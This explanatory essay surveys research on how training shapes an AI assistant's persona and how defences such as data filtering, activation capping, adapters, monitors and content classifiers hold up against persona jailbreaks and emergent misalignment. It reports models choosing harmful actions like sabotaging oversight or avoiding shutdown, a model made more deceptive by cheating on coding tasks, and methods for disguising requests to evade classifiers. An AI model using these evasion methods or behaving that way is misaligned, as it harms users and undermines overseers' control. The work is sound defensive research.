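Training text depicts many AIs that lie, scheme and kill, and a model may learn to predict the same behaviour from the Assistant. Descriptions alone can change how a model plays a character. In a 2023 experiment recounted by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

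*Alignment Pretraining* tested the idea on a much larger scale, with four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training data about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a keyword filter had removed most documents about AI or menacing machines, about 9% of the total. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations choosing harmful actions for one model and good actions for the other.

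The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each giving an AI a choice between a good action and a harmful one that would bring it something useful, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for each question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action. In the last column, the instructions also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

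| What the model read about AI | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training, matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to questions that no document had covered. Adding the documents also lowered the average score on seven standard tests of ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the researchers added them.

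The drop from 45% to 9% cuts the odds of a harmful choice by a factor of about eight. In the running example, each hostile sentence multiplied the odds by four, so about one and a half sentences would cancel the improvement. The comparison is rough, because picking one of two printed options differs from playing a character. But an improvement that looks large on a test may be a weak defence against someone who can write as much as they like.

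In a check on the questions, GPT-5.2 chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. This shows only that the model can predict how such an AI would behave, not that it would behave that way itself. Still, a model can be a very reliable Assistant and keep a detailed picture of the opposite character.

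After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has already learned a lot about it. But when they added these documents only near the end of base training, the finished model behaved worse than the ordinary one, choosing the harmful action about 42% of the time. They did not repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

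Good documents also worked when added late. One base model was trained on them only in the final billion tokens, half of which were synthetic, and chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time. Post-training raised this rate to 9%. The researchers think this is because the post-training examples dealt with misuse, such as toxic language, and not with AIs seeking power. If late training is enough, developers could improve an existing base model without training a new one from scratch.

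The researchers also rewrote thousands of out-of-copyright works to include virtuous AIs, giving *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, a steadfast AI companion. A model trained on these stories chose harmful actions far more often than one trained on the targeted documents. Most of a novel is about things other than the AI's conduct, and the targeted documents also closely resembled the test questions.

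Training on documents about good AIs made the Assistant behave better by default, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples could still replace it with something worse. All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and none was consistently better than the rest. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on documents about good AIs recommended absolute censorship.

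### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers can also filter training data to try to limit the dangerous knowledge available to any harmful persona that does appear. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons, using less dangerous biology as a stand-in. Their filter searched each document for suspicious terms, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strictest version removed 8% to 9% of documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

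The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two question formats, and their unrelated abilities didn't suffer. Giving them sixteen worked examples, or adding strings found by automated search, recovered little of the missing knowledge, as measured by that format. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pre-training within several hundred steps.

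But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer to a question, these models found the answer about as well as the ordinary one did. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. No combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

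These experiments tested prompt attacks but not persona jailbreaks. The models had no chat training, so they had no Assistant persona to replace and no trained refusals to bypass. Filtering should still give some protection against persona jailbreaks, because a villain persona can't reveal facts the model never learned. However, the persona could lie, insult people or encourage violence, since these take no specialist knowledge.

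### Why a character is harder to remove

Filtering training data works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe two other projects that removed toxic and other harmful text before training. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien's group tested one set of these models, filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to hostile fine-tuning, and they remained vulnerable to prompts containing harmful examples.

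Their tentative explanation is that technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them. A tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge. A harmful persona is more like a tendency than a fact, since a model can learn about cruelty and deceit from novels, history books, court reports and family quarrels. The web pages that activated villain features included survivors' accounts of abuse. Even if a filter caught all of this material, a prompt could describe the missing character, much as the biology passage supplied the missing fact.

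Adding text also had opposite effects in the two cases. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false biology, hoping to make the dangerous facts harder to recover. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, which started from O'Brien's unfiltered model, adding documents about good AIs worked far better than filtering out documents about bad ones, so it may be easier to teach a model a better character than to make it forget a worse one.

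A model that never learned what villains are like would also be less useful, because it would struggle to recognise a scam, warn someone about a manipulative partner or write a thriller. It might not understand what to refuse either. When *Alignment Pretraining* gave its base models personality questionnaires, the filtered model scored higher than the ordinary one on traits such as psychopathy. Its answers were closer to random guessing, which the researchers attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. The documents about good AIs often described an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, so they taught the model about harmful characters as well as good ones.

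### Documents added midway

After most of pre-training but before post-training, some developers train the model on documents about the character they want it to have, a method called alignment midtraining. Post-training can demonstrate only some of the situations a model will meet, and developers hope the documents will guide it in the others. Chloe Li and colleagues reported in 2026 that training on such documents changes what a model later learns from ambiguous examples.

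Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, confirmed this and then looked for ways to make it fail. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on the profit documents chose the most profitable option 92% of the time.

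The researchers then repeated the training, replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the other motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. The documents about the charter had totalled 190 million tokens.

Bayes' rule suggests why so few examples mattered. An example that both motives explain equally well has a likelihood ratio of one, so even thousands of them leave the odds unchanged, and the earlier documents determine the outcome. Each conflicting example, however, shifts the odds towards the other motive. This also fits the finding in *Alignment Pretraining* that models kept their good behaviour through a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming, which presumably gave little evidence about an AI's motives.

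The charter model seemed unchanged in conversation. Its answers still showed knowledge of the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. Apparently a good persona can be dormant too, and asking the model about its values wouldn't have revealed the difference.

Documents were also a poor substitute for demonstrations. The charter had seven rules, and in another test the fine-tuning examples covered only five. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the large model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. This benefit shrank when the researchers used general descriptions in place of documents that showed dispatchers applying those two rules. The task was artificial and involved no jailbreaks. Baines and colleagues point out that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

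### Refusal training and character training

Refusal training mainly changes how the Assistant responds to harmful requests. Character training also covers ordinary conversations, rewarding answers that express chosen traits such as honesty or care for the user.

Under the persona selection model, both kinds of training are evidence about the Assistant's character, but a refusal is rather weak evidence. A kind person would refuse to help with a poisoning, but so would a timid person, a bureaucrat or a villain who thinks someone is watching. Good behaviour across many subjects rules out more of these characters, although neither kind of training deletes the other characters from the model. Character training should therefore give the model a fuller picture of the Assistant, though this is a prediction from the theory, not a measured result.

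Developers can prepare a model for persona jailbreaks by including disguised requests in its training examples. About 50,000 of Olmo 3's 2.15 million supervised examples (2.3%) come from a collection called WildJailbreak. A model trained this way may learn to refuse while playing a role, or it may learn only to recognise familiar prompts. One famous amoral persona never worked in Shetty's tests, which suggests that recognition explains some of the improvement.

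Measurements of how much either kind of training helps against persona jailbreaks in particular are hard to find. Latif's group measured the benefit of post-training only on undisguised requests. All three models in Lu's experiments had been through post-training and still gave harmful answers to most persona jailbreaks. Without the same test on the base models, we can't tell whether post-training had helped a lot or hardly at all. Researchers could find out by giving the same persona prompts to the public copies of Olmo 3 saved at each stage of training.

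### What safety training may cost fiction

Training a model to be good may make it worse at writing bad characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 18 versions of leading models the profiles of 800 fictional characters and had them continue a scene as each character. Another AI model deducted points for behaviour inconsistent with the profile. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral heroes to 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists, so the models seem to have had more trouble with selfishness than with a villain's added malice.

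Models playing villains often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene from a fantasy novel, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her insult the king, who flew into a rage and threatened her. GLM-4.6, which scored best at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression.

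The drop is clear, but safety training may not have caused it. The researchers didn't compare any model before and after safety training, and a convincing schemer may be harder to write than a convincing hero. They cite the Claude models as strongly safety-trained models that did badly, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored even lower. Among the ten most common traits, loyalty had the largest penalty in villains, though there is no obvious reason safety training would suppress it.

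Yi's scores measure how faithfully a model plays a character, and a model that plays villains badly can still be unsafe. It might make a scheming villain shout, for example, and still give a criminal working instructions. Safety training could therefore make a model worse at writing fiction without doing much to prevent jailbreaks.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new task, and the examples may include bad behaviour that nobody has noticed or can easily remove. Inoculation prompting, introduced in 2025 by Tan and colleagues and by Wichers and colleagues, keeps the bad answers but changes the requests. If the data contain insecure code, for instance, the developers change each request to ask for insecure code. They leave out this added instruction when people use the model.

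Marks and colleagues explain this in terms of what each training example implies about the Assistant. Insecure code that nobody asked for is evidence of malice, but if someone asks for it, a helpful programmer is about as likely to write it as a malicious one. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, so more examples barely change the odds that the Assistant is malicious.

*Alignment Pretraining* lists inoculation prompting and activation steering as the best defences against emergent misalignment. Both protect against bad training data. Betley's experiment had already shown the effect that inoculation prompting relies on, because models trained on insecure code didn't become broadly misaligned when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code.

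Inoculation may be less suitable as a defence against jailbreaks. An inoculated model still learns the bad behaviour, but as something to do on request, and a persona jailbreak is a request to behave badly. Su's experiment showed that a model can firmly tie malice to a trigger phrase. An inoculation prompt could become a similar trigger, though its wording would make the bad behaviour look like obedience rather than malice. Giving the same persona jailbreaks to inoculated and ordinary copies of a model would show whether this happens.

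### Preventative steering

Preventative steering also makes bad examples less informative, but it works on the activations instead of the words. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, added the vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, during fine-tuning and stopped adding it afterward. The vector pushes the model toward the trait during training so that the weights, the numbers that training permanently adjusts, need to shift less in that direction.

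Suppose cruel answers become likely only when the model's state scores 4 on the cruelty direction, and the model normally scores 0. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers would change the weights until the model reached 4 by itself. If the developers add 4 units of the direction throughout training, the cruel answers are already likely, so the loss is low and training does little to make the weights crueller. When the developers stop adding the direction, the score should return to about 0.

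Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment similarly. They suggest that strengthening a harmful persona lowers the loss by making the bad answers more probable. If they are right, adding a harmful direction could provide some of the strengthening that training would otherwise produce.

Chen and colleagues reported that preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector to the model's activations during training, limited unwanted traits with little loss on a test of general knowledge. Subtracting the same vector from the finished model's activations did more damage to its abilities. All steering distorts the activations, but preventative steering does so only during training.

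Another approach is to block the harmful directions during fine-tuning, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Blocking stops the model from using the harmful character to fit the bad examples, while preventative steering supplies that character temporarily. Neither method removes the character, and developers have to know in advance which direction to use. Both methods were tested against bad training data, so a prompt might still activate the same direction in the finished model.

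### Repairing a model

If a model has already become misaligned, a small amount of good data can undo most of the change. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. After the same amount of training on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% of its answers counted as misaligned.

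The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour remained slightly above their original level even after more training. The model repaired with health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Training on good health advice seems to have restored the Assistant persona without fully correcting what the model had learned about programming.

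This suggests that fine-tuning had mainly changed which character answered, because a model whose characters had all become worse would presumably need more than 120 examples to relearn how the Assistant behaves. But if so few examples can bring the Assistant back, the harmful character probably remains available too. Wang and colleagues didn't test this by checking whether the repaired models were easier to jailbreak than the original.

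### An early warning

Measuring the toxic persona feature may help developers notice the problem before the model needs repair. The feature was already more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the usual test. On the mixture account, a harmful character's probability could rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. A test with a few hundred answers would probably still miss this change, but an attacker could bring out the character with a prompt five sentences shorter.

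Wang and colleagues found that the change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in their main set of fine-tuned models. The feature's activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This rise was a useful warning, because the model gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

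The method is less impressive as a way to find unknown problems, because the researchers chose the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. They partly addressed this by ranking the features again using only the fine-tuning examples, without the questions designed to draw out misbehaviour. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. Someone reading descriptions of those 100 features might well have become suspicious, but would have needed further tests to learn which could cause harm.

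## Defences applied while the model runs

Training can make a harmful persona rare without removing it, so developers also add defences that run whenever someone uses the model. Some act on the model's activations to keep it in the Assistant persona. Others monitor for a change of persona, or pass the conversation to a separate program that checks for dangerous content whichever persona is speaking.

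### A floor under the Assistant

Steering a model towards the Assistant makes persona jailbreaks less harmful, but Anthropic warns that doing it constantly could damage the model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant. At each chosen layer, it changes the activations for every token by this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

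- h is the list of activations at that layer.
- v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, scaled to a length of one.
- ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's score along the axis, also called its projection.
- τ is the lowest score that the developers allow.
- min takes the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets.

Despite its name, the method sets a minimum score, τ. Suppose τ is 5. If the model scores 2, the bracket equals −3, and subtracting −3v adds 3v, which raises the score to 5. If the model scores 6, the bracket equals 0 and nothing changes.

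Suppose activations have only two numbers and v is (0.8, 0.6). The state (1, 2) has a score of 2. Adding 3v changes the state to (3.4, 3.8), which has a score of 5. Along the direction at right angles to v, (−0.6, 0.8), the state scores 1 both before and after. At that layer, capping changes only the distance from the Assistant. This may be why it does so little damage to the model's abilities, but it is also a limitation. The angel and the demon in Lu's experiments were about equally far from the Assistant, so most of the difference between them must lie in directions that capping doesn't change.

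A floor on the score should work better against long prompts than ordinary steering. On the mixture account, steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds of the Assistant, and enough hostile text can outweigh it. Capping keeps the score at or above τ at the capped layers, however long the prompt is. An attacker would have to get a harmful answer from a model that still scores as the Assistant.

To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues scored 912,000 sample answers, some from the Assistant and some from other characters, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. It is also close to the average score of the Assistant's own answers, so capping presumably adjusts many ordinary answers slightly too, although Anthropic calls it a light-touch method.

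Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B (layers 46 to 53) and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B (layers 56 to 71).

### How many attacks still succeed

Lu and colleagues tested both capped models on 1,100 persona jailbreaks. They report that harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly.

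Other accounts of the same experiment give a smaller reduction. Anthropic's summary puts it at roughly 50%, and the rates for each model in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, agree with that figure. The table shows how many of the 1,100 attacks would still succeed according to each account.

| Model | Without capping | With capping, at the rates in the article | With capping, if harmful answers fell by 60% |
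|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% (about 910) | 41% (about 450) | 33% (about 365) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% (about 715) | 33% (about 365) | 26% (about 285) |

So between a quarter and two fifths of the attacks still worked. Capping helps a lot against a user who tries one prompt, but less against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 33% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 70% of the time, compared with 96% without capping.

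The researchers also chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on the same kind of jailbreak and the same ability tests. With 1,100 prompts, luck can't explain much of such a large fall. The greater worry is that the setting suits these particular attacks. The prompts date from 2023, before capping existed, and nobody rewrote them to get past it. GAO's investigators failed with prewritten prompts but succeeded when they improvised, so capping could do much worse against attackers who adapt.

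Capping is also untested on the kind of model most people use. Lu and colleagues report results for only two models, neither among the most capable, and they turned off Qwen's written reasoning.

### Capping in troubling conversations

Lu and colleagues also replayed a few harmful conversations with capping switched on. In one of the original conversations, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, the model recognised the later messages as signs of serious distress.

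In another conversation, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and then withdrew from everyone else. Uncapped Qwen promised to stay with the user forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With capping, it still comforted the user but encouraged contact with other people. Lu and colleagues claim only that the original replies were clearly wrong, not that the capped replies were the best way to answer someone at risk.

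The user's messages were identical in both runs, although a real person who got a better reply early on might never have written the later ones. Capping was also on from the first message, so these replays show that it can keep a conversation from going wrong. Correcting one that has already gone wrong may be harder, because the model's earlier harmful replies would still be in the text as evidence about who is speaking.

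The researchers also replayed the jailbreak that told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information. Capped Qwen still took the role, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused, and its score never dropped as it usually did. Without capping, Qwen had refused in only half of the runs when a harmful question followed a series of ordinary how-to questions, which an attacker has no reason to ask.

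### A floor measured in English

Lu and colleagues set the floor using English conversations. In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues measured Qwen's ordinary answers in 31 languages against that floor. On average, only the English answers were above it, and answers in languages with little web text were generally the furthest below.

Capping would therefore change Qwen's normal state in all of those languages, even when the user asked something harmless. Yoo and colleagues measured positions but didn't apply capping, so its effect on the answers is unknown. The extra push might help in languages where jailbreaks tend to work better, or it might make ordinary answers worse. Yoo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to set a separate floor for each language.

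The English axis seems to transfer better than the English floor. Across nine languages, steering Qwen away from the Assistant along each language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English one. Strong steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful help by about the same amount with either axis. Developers might be able to keep one axis and recalibrate only the floor for each language, which would be much less work.

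### A defence with adjustable strength

Capping holds the model near whatever Assistant its training produced. Another approach is to add good character while the model runs, as OpenAI did when it repaired misaligned models by strengthening a single Assistant feature. This was the only helpful feature that didn't make the models less coherent when strengthened. But the experiment dealt with bad training data, not jailbreaks.

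Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested a related idea against jailbreaks. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents in which AIs follow principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Some were conversations about difficult decisions and others were stories. Another set of similar size followed a handbook on careful work that contained no moral values. The researchers trained a small addition to the model's weights, called an adapter, on each set and then combined the two:

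new weights = W + α(A − K)

W is the model's original weights, A is the adapter trained on the constitution, K is the adapter trained on the handbook, and α sets the strength. Subtracting K removes what the two adapters have in common, such as the documents' shared style and format. A provider can change α from one conversation to the next, which isn't possible with ordinary training.

Although the documents contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests, the combined adapter helped Qwen3.5-4B resist attacks that build up over several turns. It raised the model's success rate by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the gain from steering the model towards refusal. The constitution adapter alone gave about 15 points, so the subtraction roughly doubled the gain. An adapter trained only on the handbook made the model easier to attack, which fits earlier findings that even harmless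 fine-tuning can weaken safety.

Lowet and Kurzeja also tried instructing the model to behave well. This worked about as well as the adapter against short, fixed attacks. But when they placed long stretches of unrelated book text between the instruction and the attack, the instructed model did worse than one with no instruction. The adapter kept working because it acts on every token and doesn't depend on the model attending to an instruction much earlier in the text.

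At standard strength, the defence increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points on tests of over-refusal. It also made models somewhat worse at coding and using software tools. A provider could avoid much of this by keeping α low for most users and raising it in suspicious conversations.

The results were smaller and less consistent in three other model families, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The main tests also didn't examine persona jailbreaks separately or compare the adapters with capping, so it's unclear which would protect better against a villain prompt.

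### Watching for a change of persona

A provider has to know which conversations are suspicious to apply a defence only when it is needed. The simplest persona monitor computes the model's score along the Assistant Axis during each reply and raises an alarm if the score falls too low. A model with capping already computes this score, and the size of each correction shows how far below the floor the score was. The monitor has to read the score before the correction, because afterwards no score is below the floor.

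A low score is only weak evidence of harm, because harmless role play also lowers it. A monitor that instead used a persona vector for evil might miss a character like the drunk.

Even an accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a persona attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of other conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 90 attacks and flag 4,995 harmless conversations, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. A provider could not end every flagged conversation, but it could use the alarms to decide where to apply a stronger defence or one that needs more computation.

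Businesses that rent a model from another company usually can't read its activations, because they lack access to the inside of the model. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor for coding assistants that uses only text. It measures how closely a session resembles examples of good and bad conduct, sorts the result into one of three bands, and adds the band to what the model reads next. The choice of examples affected the monitor's accuracy more than the method of comparison did. The paper uses "drift" mostly to mean poor working habits, such as forgetting an instruction or inventing an agreement with the user. It acknowledges that the evidence that the monitor makes an assistant safer is preliminary.

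A business could also remind the model of its role. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens into long coding sessions, reminding the model that it was an AI assistant and showing it the required format. The exchange improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four new formatting tasks. But a placebo with the same structure and no mention of a persona did just as well, so the improvement on these tasks doesn't seem to have come from restoring the Assistant persona.

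### Checking content whoever is speaking

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as dangerous and safe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's classifier system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system looks for dangerous content, so in principle it works the same whether the model is writing as the Assistant or as a villain.

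The previous version used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. The new system judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. Disguises also tend to make the model less capable. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%.

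Checking everything with a large classifier would be expensive, so the system works in two stages:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange using activations that the model has already computed. It works much like scoring a state along a direction, except that training chooses the direction to separate dangerous exchanges from safe ones. Averaging over neighbouring tokens prevents a single odd word from raising the alarm.
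2. If the score is high, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this purpose examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores and decides whether to block it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. This arrangement largely avoids the problem of rare attacks, because a false alarm from the probe uses a little computing time but usually doesn't cause a refusal. The two stages also tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

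The researchers paid people to attack four versions of the system, using eight questions about weapons. They recorded a serious flaw when a single method got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an undefended model would give.

| Version | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Share of real queries refused | Computing cost (previous version = 100) |
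|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and made roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw, after 30 hours of work, and no method that got all eight questions answered. This is strong protection, but one flaw is too few to show that the final version is stronger than the others. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, and attackers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although attackers learn from their failures. With automated tools and a great deal of effort, experts outside the paid programme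 did find ways to defeat the version that runs two classifiers on every question.

The refusal rate, one query in 2,000, comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025. It includes justified refusals, so wrongful refusals must have been rarer. But most people never ask about pathogens or nerve agents, and the rate could be much higher for a biologist or a chemist. In an earlier comparison, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

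The figure of 3.5 is the new system's computing use as a percentage of the previous version's, not of the model's. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that their original classifiers added 23% to the computing needed. If the previous version here also added 23%, the new system adds about 0.8%.

These figures are all for weapons. A classifier built for that subject won't stop a persona from giving bigoted opinions or encouraging a distressed user to cut off friends. Lu's jailbreaks covered 44 kinds of harm, and a company blocking them all this way would need rules and training examples for each. Some would be very hard to write. For example, the difference between comforting a lonely person and encouraging their isolation may only become clear over many messages.

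### Matching the defence to the harm

| Defence | What it needs | What it is likely to miss | Likely effect on legitimate role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | Control of the activations; a floor for each model and perhaps each language | Harm from a character close to the Assistant | Blander characters |
| Constitutional adapter | The ability to change the weights | Unclear for persona jailbreaks | More refusals |
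| Persona monitor | Access to the activations | Harm without a change of persona | False alarms |
| Text monitor or reminder | Only the conversation | Changes that don't show in the wording | Interruptions to the role |
| Content classifiers | Rules and examples for each subject; sometimes activations | Harm outside those subjects | Little, unless the story contains dangerous information |

Capping and persona monitors are useful only to the extent that jailbreaks work by changing the model's persona. In the role-play attacks that Chowdhury's group studied, the characters were respectable professionals, and much of the effect came from the scenario and instructions. Analysts and consultants are already near the Assistant's end of the axis, so capping might hardly affect them. It also wouldn't help much when a user deceives the Assistant about who they are. A content classifier is more likely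 to work in both cases, if it covers the subject of the request.

Classifiers also suit fiction better than capping does. A weapons classifier can let a thriller's villain threaten and gloat, and needs to act only if the villain recites a working recipe. Capping acts on the voice itself. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular author's voice moved models away from the Assistant, which is the movement that capping reverses. None of their four ability tests involved role play, so we don't know how much capping would hinder novelists and game designers. Running Yi's test of fictional characters on capped and uncapped copies of a model would measure this. A storytelling service could choose a lower floor, but that would weaken the protection.

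Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove all of these defences. Capping and monitors are extra steps in the software that runs the model, and a separate classifier is another program, so anyone running their own copy can leave them out. An adapter is harder to leave out if the developer merges it into the weights before release, but further training might undo it, and Lowet and Kurzeja didn't test it against attackers who have the weights. Filtering dangerous knowledge from the training data, as O'Brien's group did, gives more lasting protection against such attackers. Researchers have so far shown the benefits of capping on Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download and run without it. Capping would be more dependable on a commercial model that people can use only through the company's servers.
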